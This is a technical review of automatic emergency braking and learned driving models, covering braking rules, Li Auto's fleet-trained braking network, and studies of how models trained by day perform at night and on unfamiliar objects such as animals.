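# Night-time emergency braking and unseen obstacles: how far driving models generalise

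## Emergency braking and unfamiliar conditions

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a vehicle hard when a collision is imminent and the driver brakes too weakly or not at all. The European Union has required it on newly registered cars since July 2024, according to Betschinske and Peters (2025) in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*. The United States will require it on nearly all light vehicles built from September 2029, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

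Traditional AEB follows hand-written rules. A newer approach leaves the whole driving task, including emergency stops, to a driving model, which is a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. The network learns from recorded driving, which is mostly uneventful and often mostly in daylight. These recordings contain few goats, pushcarts or emergency stops, so it is far from certain that the network will brake for a goat at night.

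### From the sensors to the brakes

AEB uses a forward camera, a radar or both. The camera helps identify an object, and the radar measures its distance and how fast the gap is closing, as Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*, an introduction for drivers.

Betschinske and Peters built a deliberately simple AEB in which the remaining steps are easy to follow. One module lists the road users within a 60-degree field of view, out to 200 m. The next extends the motion of each of them, and of the car itself, five seconds into the future. A collision check then looks for overlaps between those paths, and passes on only the predicted collisions that persist for more than 0.3 s. The last module chooses how hard to brake, and it goes by the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction:

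time to collision = distance ÷ (speed of the car − speed of the obstacle)

A car doing 50 km/h, 28 m behind a stationary van, has a time to collision of 2 s. Betschinske and Peters's system brakes partially when the time to collision is below 1.6 s and fully when it is below 0.6 s. They based both thresholds on a commercial system from 2009.

The rule is transparent and takes little computation, but it needs accurate measurements of distance and closing speed, and an error in either shifts the moment of braking. It also assumes steady motion, which fails when the van pulls away or a pedestrian steps back. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026), Wang, Zhan and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto call such thresholds brittle under sensor noise, tracking errors and rare interactions.

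A warning normally comes before emergency braking. UN Regulation No. 152, reproduced in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, requires the warning at least 0.8 s before braking when the obstacle is another car and the system can anticipate the collision in time. The system must then demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², and the driver can override it at any time.

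In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) drove two production cars at a stationary dummy car on a test track to measure the sequence of warning and braking. The warning sounded a median of about one second before the brakes came on, and braking then went from mild to hard almost at once. Adaptive cruise control, the comfort function that keeps a gap to the car in front, began its mild braking over a much wider range of times to collision. In the standard runs, AEB stopped the car every time below 40 km/h and less consistently above that, though there were few runs.

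### Stopping distance

Whether a trigger comes early enough depends on how much road the car needs:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration. The first term is the road covered during the delay and the second is the road covered while braking. For a, a common estimate of what a passenger car can manage on a dry road is 8 m/s², which Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, also adopt. (Latin NCAP's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (for Vulnerable Road Users)* gives up to 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², for AEB.)

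With a delay of 0.5 s, a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) travels 6.9 m before it slows and 12.1 m while it slows, about 19 m in all. At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), the distances are 11.1 m and 30.9 m, about 42 m in all. A 60% increase in speed more than doubles the stopping distance because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A fixed time threshold for braking can work at one speed and fail at a higher one. Suppose a car brakes at full force when the time to collision falls to 1.6 s. At 50 km/h, the obstacle is then 22 m away and the car stops with 3 m to spare. At 80 km/h, the obstacle is 36 m away but the car needs 42 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 36 km/h.

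A rule can use the stopping distance instead. *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, from the documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, describes a module that brakes when the nearest obstacle in the car's path is closer than the stopping distance plus a margin. The default settings are cautious, with a one-second delay, gentle braking at 3 m/s² and a 2 m margin. At 50 km/h, they trigger braking 48 m from a stationary obstacle rather than 19 m. The earlier the car brakes, the likelier it is that the danger would have passed without braking, so *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) combines the distance condition with a cap on the time to collision, for example 2 s.

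### Rules and driving models

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a simulated car with both a conventional AEB and a driving model, so it shows the contrast between the two well.

The conventional part starts with an off-the-shelf detector that searches the front camera image for seven classes of object: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train and truck. A rule estimates the distance to each detected object from the bottom edge of its bounding box, assuming the road is flat, and ignores anything more than 1.3 m to either side of the planned path. It then solves the stopping distance formula for the deceleration the car needs to stop 2.5 m short of the obstacle, allowing 0.4 s for delay. If this exceeds 3 m/s², the car brakes. At 50 km/h, it starts braking about 40 m from a stationary car. An engineer can inspect every step. But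 a goat or a pushcart belongs to none of the seven classes, so unless the detector mistakes it for one of them, the rule has no bounding box from which to estimate a distance.

Rule-based braking can work without a list of object classes. Autoware's module can take obstacles directly from a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points that a laser scanner returns. By default, it counts any cluster of at least ten points as an obstacle, whatever the object is, if at least one point is more than 10 cm high. The module may therefore miss obstacles close to the ground.

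The driving model in Hiratsuka and colleagues' car takes in two camera images 0.1 s apart, the car's recent motion and a point further along the route. From these it plans accelerations and curvatures for the next 2.5 s, and it updates the plan every half second. It has no list of object classes and does not explicitly calculate time to collision. If it brakes, it does so because of associations it learned from recorded human driving.

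This model is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers build a VLA by taking a network trained on images and text, which can already describe pictures and answer questions about them, and training it further to output driving plans. They hope the model will retain the network's broad knowledge of the world, including its knowledge of goats.

A world-action model (WAM) starts instead from a network first trained to generate video. Predicting the next frames of a video requires some information about how scenes develop, and developers hope this will help the model predict how traffic moves. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that both kinds of model top the standard driving benchmarks, but that these benchmarks consist overwhelmingly of ordinary driving. They therefore do little to test whether the models generalise as developers hope.

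### Three ways to be unfamiliar

A driving model's training distribution is the mix of conditions, objects and events in the data it learned from. Anything rare in that mix or absent from it is unfamiliar to the model, or out-of-distribution. Researchers call it transfer when a model performs well on conditions or objects that a stated training set lacked. In emergency braking, three different things can be out-of-distribution, and it helps to distinguish them.

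A pedestrian at night is the same kind of object as a pedestrian at noon and calls for the same action, but the camera image is darker and noisier, with glare and headlight beams. Darkness also hides whatever lies beyond the headlights' reach, and even a model familiar with night driving would lack that information. Official documents take lighting into account. Transport Canada warns drivers that AEB may not work at night. UN Regulation No. 152 sets maximum pedestrian impact speeds only for ambient light of at least 2,000 lux, whereas the American standard includes tests at 0.2 lux or less.

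A goat or a pushcart may be well lit and in plain view and still resemble nothing in the driving data. An object is "unseen" if its kind is absent from a stated training set. A VLA whose driving data contains no goats was probably trained earlier on pictures and text that include thousands of them. Regulation also lags here. The UN requirement covers cars, bicycles, and pedestrians whose silhouette and movement "relate to a human being", but no animals. According to Transport Canada, some systems on sale do detect large animals.

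A parked car in the lane ahead on a sunny day is an ordinary object in an ordinary image, but the situation calls for a full stop at 8 m/s², and human drivers almost never brake that hard in recorded data. A model trained to imitate them has therefore had little practice in planning such a stop, even if it recognises the car. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that the situations a car may meet are endless but the actions they demand are few, so developers could teach the actions directly and rely on the model to recognise when to use them. This works only if the model still recognises those situations when the image or the object is unfamiliar.

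When a driving model approaches a goat on an unlit road at 80 km/h, the lighting, the object and the need to brake hard are all unfamiliar. If the model hits the goat, the crash alone cannot show which of the three caused it. Each has a different remedy. Night recordings address the lighting, a wider range of objects addresses the goat, and examples of hard braking address the braking. An informative experiment varies one factor and holds the other two fixed.

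### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, researchers give a model recorded sensor data and score its plan without letting the plan move the vehicle. Such tests are cheap and can use real camera images. Theodoridis and colleagues use this method, scoring the first four seconds of each plan. They acknowledge its main drawback, which is that it cannot capture a late reaction that develops over several rounds of planning.

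In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the vehicle and change what the cameras record next, so small errors can compound and a late reaction can still succeed. Such a test usually requires a test track or a simulator, whose images may not look quite real. Wang and colleagues use an intermediate method, replaying recorded drives in which the car follows the recording until the AEB triggers and a simulation takes over. The other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the car does.

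The same model can look good in one kind of test and poor in the other. On 240 recorded samples, the positions that Hiratsuka and colleagues' model planned were on average 0.34 m from those of the human driver. In closed loop, without the AEB, the same model caused collisions in an average of 34 out of 150 scenes. Averaging the error over many plans hides the few in which the car should have stopped but did not.

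### Missed hazards and false braking

Evaluating emergency braking requires both the share of real hazards that a system misses and its rate of false braking, meaning hard braking when there is no need for it. Either rate alone is nearly useless, because a car could bring the first to zero by braking all the time and the second to zero by never braking.

False braking increases the risk of a rear-end collision and reduces drivers' trust in the system. According to the introduction to UN Regulation No. 152, too much of it could encourage drivers to switch the system off.

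Designers can usually reduce missed collisions by accepting more false braking, or the reverse. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports both error rates for a last-resort brake. With obstacles crossing the vehicle's path, the brake missed 24.2% of avoidable collisions and braked falsely in 1.12% of 71,497 harmless trials, a balance that suits a backup to a more capable main system. With a braking vehicle ahead, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, but those trials included only 18 harmless cases, and it braked in four of them.

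Hiratsuka and colleagues met the same trade-off when they added the conventional AEB to their driving model. Scenes with collisions that were the car's own fault fell from an average of 34 to 11, but in the first set of runs, scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. They had also narrowed the zone that the AEB monitors to suppress false braking. Half of the 12 at-fault collisions left in that first set involved obstacles that entered the narrow zone too late or never. Since they tuned the thresholds on the same 150 scenes, the gain may well be smaller on others.

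Counting false braking also requires a definition of "needless", which could be based on what drivers expect, some measure of danger, or the outcome. Betschinske and Peters use the outcome, and treat braking as justified if the car would have collided without slowing down. In recorded traffic the driver has often braked too, so they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. To do this, they assume that the car kept to its observed path at constant acceleration.

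The American standard tests for unnecessary braking in two harmless scenes. The car drives at 80 km/h, first over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and then between two parked vehicles 4.5 m apart, and the automatic emergency braking must not add 0.25 g or more of braking. Both tests take place in daylight, so a system that braked unnecessarily only at night would pass them.

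## Emergency braking learned from fleet data

A carmaker's fleet records far more driving than anyone could label by hand. Wang and colleagues at Li Auto used up to a billion short windows of this driving to train a neural network that decides when to brake, then installed it in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. To their knowledge, this was the first learned automatic emergency braking (AEB) system in mass production. The network replaces only the hand-written rule that triggers braking. Other software still finds and tracks the obstacles, which matters a great deal for darkness and unseen objects.

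### From tracked objects to a braking decision

The network's input is the position, velocity, acceleration and heading of the car and of each tracked road user over the last 60 frames, which is three seconds at the network's rate of 20 Hz. These numbers come from the car's perception software, and the network receives no images.

A small network first turns each road user's state in each frame into 64 numbers. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each item in a list, merges the 60 frames of each road user into one description. A second attention layer relates these descriptions to one another and to the car's own motion. The network then calculates the probability that the car should brake, and the AEB triggers if this exceeds a fixed threshold. Other parts of the system determine how hard the car brakes.

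Wang and colleagues do not list object type among the network's inputs. A goat that the perception software tracks accurately therefore produces much the same input as a pedestrian moving the same way, and the network may well brake for it. If the software fails to track the goat, the network receives no input about it, and better training of the network cannot make up for that. Darkness, too, can affect the network only through missing, late or inaccurate tracks.

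*Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such faults affect braking in Li Auto's rule-based AEB. Dust can register as an obstacle and cause false braking, and the software may fail to detect a road user behind another object. The AEB also checks that an object has existed for some time before braking for it, so if the tracker loses the object and then gives it a new identity number, the check starts again and braking comes late. The paper attributes these identity changes to unstable detection, so they could be more common at night, although it gives no figures by lighting. A network that relies on three seconds of history could suffer from the same interruptions.

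### Labels for braking

Wang and colleagues built their labelled data by cutting 10,000 recorded events into about a million windows, of which 20% are labelled "brake". Annotators differ in how much risk they tolerate, so the labels are least reliable near the moment when braking should begin.

Judging real AEB activations is no easier. Betschinske and Peters note that test engineers often fall back on human judgement to decide whether an activation was justified. Hao and colleagues report that analysts at Li Auto sort activations into three classes: true (the car braked on time and avoided a collision), false (there was no threat) and delayed (the threat was real but the car braked too late). In a set of about 100,000 activations, the ratio of true to false to delayed was roughly 50:1:1.

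The analysts' "false" and "delayed" labels are almost always right, but about 1% of the activations they label "true" are false or delayed. Because so many activations are labelled "true", this 1% makes up about a fifth of all false and delayed activations in the set.

Hao and colleagues trained a second network to help with the sorting. They created more examples of errors by altering recorded activations, for instance by moving the obstacle one car's width to the side so that braking became unnecessary. When the network is set to find 90% of the false or delayed activations, about 60% of those it flags are actually false or delayed, so people still check them. Its performance also fell by 1.5% over three to four months without retraining, because updates to the perception software changed its inputs. Training data can therefore go out of date even if nothing changes on the road.

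### Training on unlabelled driving

Wang and colleagues' unlabelled data come straight from the fleet and consist overwhelmingly of harmless driving. To use them, the researchers train two networks. A "teacher" assigns a braking probability to each unlabelled window, and a "student" learns from these machine-made labels as well as from the human ones:

student's loss = error on human labels + m × error on the teacher's labels

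The error is the cross-entropy, which is large when a network gives a low probability to the label. The factor m is 1 if the label passes a plausibility check and 0 if it fails.

The teacher has to learn which labels help the student:

teacher's loss = error on human labels + penalty for implausible alarms + student's error on human labels after a trial update

For the last term, the training program updates the student once on the teacher's labels and tests it on windows with human labels. It then calculates how a small change in the teacher would have altered the test result, and adjusts the teacher accordingly. The finished student is installed in the cars.

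This feedback can also spread mistakes, because unreliable human labels make the teacher worse and the student then learns from it. Wang and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary network on the labelled data and find the windows it misclassifies near the start of braking. They remove the labels from these windows, about 70,000, and add the windows to the unlabelled pool. This probably removes many doubtful labels. But a window can also be hard to classify because the hazard is unusual, and the procedure does not distinguish such windows from those with unreliable labels.

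The mismatch between the two kinds of data can also make the teacher confident that braking is necessary in obviously safe traffic, because the teacher learns from labelled events in which braking is common. If the braking probability exceeds 0.9 when the time to collision is more than 10 s, the plausibility check rejects the teacher's label and the teacher incurs a penalty.

The check rejects false alarms, but no equivalent check rejects a "do not brake" label when a collision is imminent. If the teacher misses a type of hazard, the student will tend to miss it too, unless the human-labelled windows contain enough examples to correct the teacher.

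Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the student's average loss on the road:

average loss ≤ loss on accepted labels + B × share of accepted labels that are wrong + B × share of windows rejected

Here B is the largest loss a single window can cause. The bound comes from assuming the worst case for every rejected window and every wrong label. Another term accounts for any difference between the fleet data and the driving the student will encounter. Wang and colleagues expect this term to shrink with larger and more varied data.

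Each of these terms is an average over all driving. If goats on unlit roads appear in one window in a million, they add at most a millionth of B to the average loss, even if the student fails every time. A low average loss is therefore almost no evidence that the student handles goats well.

### Scores in replayed scenes

Wang and colleagues tested the network on 15-second recordings of 2,000 accidents and 6,000 harmless scenes that could make an AEB system brake unnecessarily. They chose the scenes by hand to cover situations such as turns, cut-ins, crossing road users and wrong-way traffic, and kept the recordings out of the training data.

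Their two scores give partial credit, so neither is a plain detection rate or false braking rate. In the safety score, a scene counts as 1 if the car avoids the collision. Otherwise it counts as the share of its speed that the car loses before impact, so a car that starts braking at 50 km/h and hits the obstacle at 20 km/h scores 0.6. In the comfort score, a harmless scene counts as 1 if the AEB stays off. Otherwise it counts as 1 minus the share of speed that needless braking removes. Both scores are averages multiplied by 100.

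| Method | Safety score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|
| Li Auto's production rule | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Network trained on labelled data only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
| Self-training | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| Noisy Student | 62.4 | 85.7 |
| Teacher with feedback, without the corrections | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| Wang and colleagues' full method | 67.8 | 97.7 |

The last four methods used the same 100 million unlabelled windows. Self-training and Noisy Student are older ways of learning from machine-made labels, in which the teacher gets no feedback from the student. With labelled data alone, the network was hardly safer than the rule and braked needlessly more often. The three simpler ways of adding unlabelled data improved safety but increased needless braking further. Only the full method beat the rule on both safety and needless braking.

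The corrections account for most of this difference. Together, the plausibility check and the penalty raised the uncorrected method's comfort score from 81.7 to 97.2 and its safety score from 62.4 to 66.7. Feedback from the student also helped. Without it, the full method scored only 65.9 for safety and 93.8 for comfort.

Because a scene can lose at most one point, the scores give a minimum number of failures. With the full method, the car collided in at least 644 of the 2,000 accident scenes and braked needlessly in at least about 140 of the 6,000 harmless ones. With the rule, the minimums were about 1,050 and about 226. The true numbers are probably higher, since many scenes will have lost only part of a point. These counts also do not translate into rates on the road, where misleading scenes are much rarer.

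In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues increased the unlabelled data from a million windows to a billion while keeping the labelled data and the number of training steps fixed. The safety score rose steadily and the comfort score stayed high. This is good evidence that the extra data, rather than longer training, raised the safety score, but it does not show in which kinds of scene the driving improved.

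### Results on the road

For the first 10 million km, the network ran in shadow mode, logging its decisions without applying the brakes. Experts reviewed every logged activation and found more than 100 correct ones for each false one.

Wang and colleagues do not give the number of activations, so this ratio does not show how often the system brakes needlessly. A system with 100 correct activations and 1 false one has the same 100:1 ratio as a system with 10,000 correct and 100 false, but over the same distance the second would brake needlessly a hundred times as often.

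The ratio also leaves out every hazard the network missed. There may be many, since designers accept more missed hazards to keep false activations extremely rare, as *Vision Zero* (2019) explains.

If reviewers mislabelled 1% of the "correct" activations, as in Hao and colleagues' data, a reported ratio of 100:1 would hide half of the faulty activations. Wang and colleagues' experts double-checked each case, which should reduce such errors. But they had no separate class for delayed activations, so late braking for a real hazard may have counted as correct.

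The network then controlled the brakes for more than a billion kilometres over six months. Cars drove 35% further per accident than with the rule alone, or 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. This is the most direct evidence that the learned trigger improves safety, and it covers far more driving than any test track could. But Wang and colleagues publish only the relative improvement and do not explain how they matched the two groups for season, roads or drivers, so differences in these factors could account for some of the improvement.

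### Darkness and unseen objects in the fleet study

Wang and colleagues state that the deployed network "generalizes well across diverse traffic, lighting, and weather conditions". Their evidence is a figure with selected activations from the fleet, which gives no success rate. Every example shows the network triggering, so the figure cannot show cases where it should have triggered but didn't. The paper gives no count of night-time cases and does not break down the test scores, the 100:1 ratio or the accident figures by lighting.

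The test scenes contain vehicles and vulnerable road users, a category that usually means pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The paper reports nothing on animals or pushcarts.

Even a breakdown of the results would not have shown transfer, because the unlabelled windows follow the fleet's natural mix of driving and so almost certainly include night driving and probably some animals. To test transfer to darkness, the researchers would have to remove all night recordings from the labelled and unlabelled data and then test the network at night.

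A breakdown would still be useful, because a good overall ratio of correct to false activations can hide a poor one at night. Suppose the network triggers 1,000 times, 50 of them at night. An overall ratio above 100:1 allows up to nine false activations. If all nine occurred at night, the night-time ratio would be less than 5:1.

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) evaluates a system that uses the camera to confirm obstacles found by radar. In two sets of daytime samples, about 77% of the confirmed obstacles were real. In 92 evening samples, only 27% were, because street lights and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the image. The combined figure of 66% is therefore misleading for evening driving. The system confirmed nearly all the real obstacles in every condition, so the problem at night was false alarms rather than misses.

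Developers can also search fleet data for rare hazards to add to the training set. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) does this for a system that predicts collisions from dashcam video. An earlier version, trained on about 40,000 labelled videos, was unreliable at detecting danger from crossing animals and at junctions at night, because its training data contained too few examples. The developers ran that version on millions of unlabelled drives and had people check the clips it rated as risky. This search tends to miss the same hazards as the earlier version, so they also used a database that indexes driving by time of day, weather and detected objects. The new training set has 178,500 labelled videos, and the tests include ten groups of rare conditions. Another option is to construct the missing examples, as Theodoridis and colleagues do by fine-tuning on edited scenes.

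### Combining a rule with a language model

A network that works from camera images could respond to objects that the perception software does not list. *Dual-AEB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast braking rule with a multimodal language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text.

The conventional rule uses time to collision and overlapping paths, calculated over the next three seconds. The system can act on the rule's decision at once, or pass it as a sentence to the language model along with the camera images. The model describes the scene, names the critical objects, and confirms or changes the decision. A small additional layer converts its answer into a braking signal between 0 and 1. In half of the training examples, the rule's decision was wrong, so that the model would not simply learn to copy it.

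On clips from real accident videos, the smaller of two versions detected 73.8% of the cases that required emergency braking, and 72.9% of its braking decisions were correct. A simpler system based on an object detector detected 39.0% of the cases, and 26.6% of its braking decisions were correct. A third of the clips required emergency braking, so the language model must have braked unnecessarily in about one in seven of the others. Ordinary driving is easier than accident footage, but a system with an error rate anywhere near this would be unusable on the road.

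The system was also tested in a closed-loop simulator. A driving model called VAD had 70.2 collisions per 100 scenarios by itself, 56.4 with the rule, 53.4 with the language model and 50.9 with both. The rule alone achieved most of the reduction that the two achieved together. The share of scenarios that the car completed successfully stayed at 10%, since better braking does not correct a bad path.

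The system's main weakness is its slow response. On a computer suitable for a car, the full sequence of answers took 4.86 s even after optimisation. A shortened version that gives only the decision took 1.21 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 m. The rule can compensate for this delay when it recognises the object. For objects outside the rule's classes, the system depends on the language model, so its response is slowest for the objects that most require the model's broader knowledge.

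Zhang and colleagues mention animals that suddenly appear on rural roads but report no results for them. Their scene descriptions include the time of day and visibility, so they could have compared day and night, but they report no such comparison.

### Tuning a camera-based brake

The results depend strongly on the settings of the conventional AEB that Hiratsuka and colleagues added to their driving model. The AEB estimates the closing speed by fitting a straight line to the last second of distance measurements. If the car needs to brake, it aims for 1.2 times the deceleration that the formula requires, within limits of 3 and 8 m/s². If the time to collision is below 3 s but hard braking is not yet necessary, it only prevents the car from accelerating.

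To tune the system, the researchers replayed camera images from simulated drives in which the AEB had been off. The first configuration triggered at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. It also triggered falsely in 29 of 46 sampled drives without an incident.

Most of the false braking came from cars parked at the kerb. When the camera views a car at an angle, the bottom corners of its bounding box extend beyond the wheels, so the rule places part of the parked car in the path ahead. Hiratsuka and colleagues therefore used only the central 40% of the box's bottom edge. They also narrowed the monitored zone and raised the deceleration at which braking starts.

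| Part of bottom edge used | Zone on each side of path | Braking threshold | Triggered ≥1 s before impact | False braking in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (first configuration) | 1.6 m | 2 m/s² | 38 of 41 | 29 of 46 |
| All | 1.6 m | 3 m/s² | 36 of 41 | 38 of 62 |
| Central 40% (chosen) | 1.3 m | 3 m/s² | 29 of 41 | 19 of 62 |
| Central 40% | 1.3 m | 4 m/s² | 29 of 41 | 17 of 62 |

The chosen configuration braked falsely in 31% of clean runs, down from 63% with the first configuration, and the share of collisions with a timely trigger also fell, from 93% to 71%. The clean runs came from different samples, and 41 collisions are too few for tight confidence limits. But the second and third rows of the table use the same 62 clean runs and show much the same trade-off.

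A threshold of 4 m/s² would have triggered braking in time just as often, with slightly less false braking. However, the simulator's scoring favours early braking because it does not penalise a car for being hit from behind by another vehicle.

None of this tuning helps with a goat or a pushcart, because the detector has no class for either. Hiratsuka and colleagues also do not report results by lighting, but the design suggests that darkness could delay braking. The rule needs at least six distance measurements, which take half a second at 10 Hz, and it starts counting again whenever the detector misses the object or the estimated distance jumps by more than 4 m. In one simulated collision, such a jump delayed braking until about 0.5 s before impact. If the detector missed a dimly lit pedestrian for a single frame, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 7 m before the rule had enough measurements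 again.

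## How darkness affects a model trained by day

Darkness removes information from the camera image and makes the rest look unlike the daytime images a model learned from. In a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Kidd and Spivey (2024) cite earlier research in which pedestrian braking systems on production cars reduced crashes by day but not at night. Either effect of darkness could explain this difference.

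Some widely used datasets contain almost no night driving. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) reports that of two datasets researchers use to predict whether a pedestrian will cross the road, one has 3 night clips among 347 and the other has none.

### What a camera loses at night

A camera pixel counts photons, which arrive at random. If N photons arrive on average, the count typically varies by about √N, so

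signal-to-noise ratio = N ÷ √N = √N

If a pixel receives 10,000 photons by day and 100 at night, the noise rises from 1% of the signal to 10%. By day, a coat 5% darker than the road behind it differs from the road by five times the noise. At night the difference is only half the noise, which is too small to separate the coat from the road using a single pixel. Averaging neighbouring pixels helps, but it reduces detail.

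A camera can also collect more light by exposing each image for longer. To allow this, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) lowered their camera's rate in *DarkDriving* from 10 images a second by day to 6 at night. At that rate, Hiratsuka and colleagues' braking rule would take 0.83 s instead of 0.5 s to collect its six distance measurements. At 50 km/h, the car would travel another 4.6 m in the extra 0.33 s.

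Longer exposure also blurs anything that moves. With an exposure of 1/30 s, a cyclist crossing at 18 km/h moves 17 cm while the camera records one image. Wang, Yang and colleagues drove at about 14 km/h to avoid blur, but a car in traffic cannot go that slowly.

Bright lights can also hide pedestrians. In Takken and You's footage of New York, illuminated billboards wash out the pedestrians in some images and light up the street in others. Glare makes pedestrians harder for human drivers to see too. In *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night*, 20 drivers on a closed circuit recognised only 5% of pedestrians in the hardest condition, which combined dipped headlights, black clothing and glare.

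### How far ahead headlights reveal a pedestrian

On an unlit road, a driver can't see a pedestrian in dark clothes until the headlights reach them. The human-factors website Visual Expert cites a study in which the average driver saw such a pedestrian, standing just to the right of the car, from 150 feet (46 m). For 90% of the drivers, the distance was between 15 and 76 m. Trafiko's *Driving in the Dark*, a Swedish guide for learner drivers, gives a shorter distance of 20–30 m for dipped headlights, and 150 m for main beam. The guide presents these figures as examples, not measurements.

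Solving the stopping distance formula for speed gives the fastest a car can go and still stop within a distance D:

v = −a·t + √(a²·t² + 2·a·D)

The table uses the same delay of 0.5 s and deceleration of 8 m/s² as before.

| Pedestrian becomes visible at | Fastest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|
| 15 m (near end of the 90% range) | 43 km/h |
| 25 m (middle of Trafiko's range for dipped headlights) | 59 km/h |
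| 46 m (average driver) | 84 km/h |
| 76 m (far end of the 90% range) | 112 km/h |

The average detection distance of 46 m leaves 27 m to spare at 50 km/h, where the car needs 19 m to stop, but only 4 m at 80 km/h, where it needs 42 m. If the pedestrian becomes visible at 30 m, a car travelling at 80 km/h hits them at about 50 km/h even though it brakes as hard as it can.

These distances are for human eyes, and a camera may do better or worse. But they mean that a night-time collision at 80 km/h is not necessarily a failure to generalise.

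Whether a driving model detects an obstacle at night can depend more on clothing than on how familiar the object is. *Contrast Sensitivity and Night Driving in Older People* describes a night-driving simulator in which a man in black had a contrast of 29% with his background, compared with 81% for a man in grey and 87% for a wild boar. A model trained without any boars could still be more likely to detect the boar than the man in black.

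### Training by day and testing at night

Sevinc, Wu and Cruz (2025), in *Towards Closing the Domain Gap with Event Cameras*, trained driving models mostly on day recordings or mostly on night recordings, then tested each model on both. They did this with recordings of the same drives from two sensors, an ordinary greyscale camera and an event camera. In an event camera, a pixel produces a signal only when its brightness changes by a certain proportion, so an edge moving past should produce similar signals by day and at night.

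The researchers took about 130,000 pairs of images from day recordings and as many from night recordings. They combined each 50 ms of the event camera's output into one image so that a standard image network could use it. They trained on the first 85% of each recording and tested on the last 15%. The day-biased training set contains all the day images plus up to a quarter as many night images, a mix of roughly 80:20, and the night-biased set is the reverse.

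From each image, the network had to predict the human driver's steering angle. Sevinc and colleagues report the root-mean-square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large ones, and the explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (variance of the errors ÷ variance of the true angles)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average angle scores 0.

| Test images | Camera | Error, matching training | Error, opposite training | Increase in error | Explained variance, matching → opposite |
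|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Greyscale | 12.55° | 18.07° | 44% | 0.645 → 0.263 |
| Night | Event | 8.10° | 11.81° | 46% | 0.852 → 0.685 |
| Day | Greyscale | 16.49° | 19.19° | 16% | 0.388 → 0.172 |
| Day | Event | 11.60° | 17.30° | 49% | 0.698 → 0.327 |

At night, day-biased training raised the error by almost the same proportion for both cameras, but the event camera's errors were smaller to begin with. Its day-biased model even steered slightly better at night than the greyscale model with night-biased training. By day, night-biased training raised the event camera's error more, by 5.7° against 2.7° for the greyscale camera. Sevinc and colleagues conclude that event cameras perform more consistently across lighting conditions, but the support for this comes mainly from the night tests.

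A second experiment is a better test of transfer because it removed the opposite lighting from the training data altogether. Tested at night, the day-only models had an explained variance of −0.03 with the greyscale camera and 0.03 with the event camera, no better than always guessing the average. When night images made up about a fifth of the training data, these figures rose to 0.26 and 0.69. Models using the event camera therefore benefited much more from a little night data, but they still needed some.

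The comparison probably favours the event camera somewhat. The average brightness of the greyscale images, on a scale from 0 to 255, fell from 160 by day to 14 at night, which is almost black. A modern car camera might well record more in the dark. For each model, the researchers also kept the version from the stage of training that scored best on the test images, which raises all the scores.

These experiments don't test braking. The models only steer, and the researchers removed all images recorded below 15 km/h. An event camera could also have a weakness in emergency braking, because an obstacle straight ahead hardly moves across the image until the car is close. It may therefore produce few events when early detection matters most.

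### What the night datasets measure

Ordinary day and night recordings differ in traffic as well as light. *Drive&Gen* (2025) tests a planner on real driving between 22:00 and 04:00 and notes that having less traffic can make planning easier. In some cases, the planner's average path error was therefore lower at night than across all the test driving.

DarkDriving avoids this problem by keeping the scene the same. On a closed test field at Chang'an University in China, an automated car followed the same paths by day and at night, past parked cars that stayed in place. The researchers then matched the images by position to get 9,538 pairs that line up to within centimetres. The pairs cover 12 kinds of night lighting, from no street lights to oncoming high beams.

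In the DarkDriving tests, training on daytime images made a detector worse at night. A general-purpose object detector scored 0.316 at finding cars in the night images. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cars and false detections. After fine-tuning on daytime images from the same test field, the detector scored 0.166 at night, roughly half its earlier score. Wang, Yang and colleagues give no daytime scores, so the full gap between day and night remains unknown. They labelled only cars and tested only detection, so DarkDriving has no results for pedestrians, animals or braking.

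NightSteps comes closer to a braking decision because the task is to judge whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Takken and You cut two-second clips from night-time dashcam footage of six cities and showed 115 of them to five people and two general-purpose AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5.

| | Correct answers | Share of actual crossings predicted |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of five) | 88% | 86% |
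| ChatGPT | 79% | 66% |
| Gemini | 60% | 53% |

Only 32 of the 115 pedestrians crossed, so answering "no" every time would have been right in 72% of clips. Gemini did worse than that and ChatGPT only a little better. ChatGPT missed 11 of the 32 crossings and predicted 13 that did not happen.

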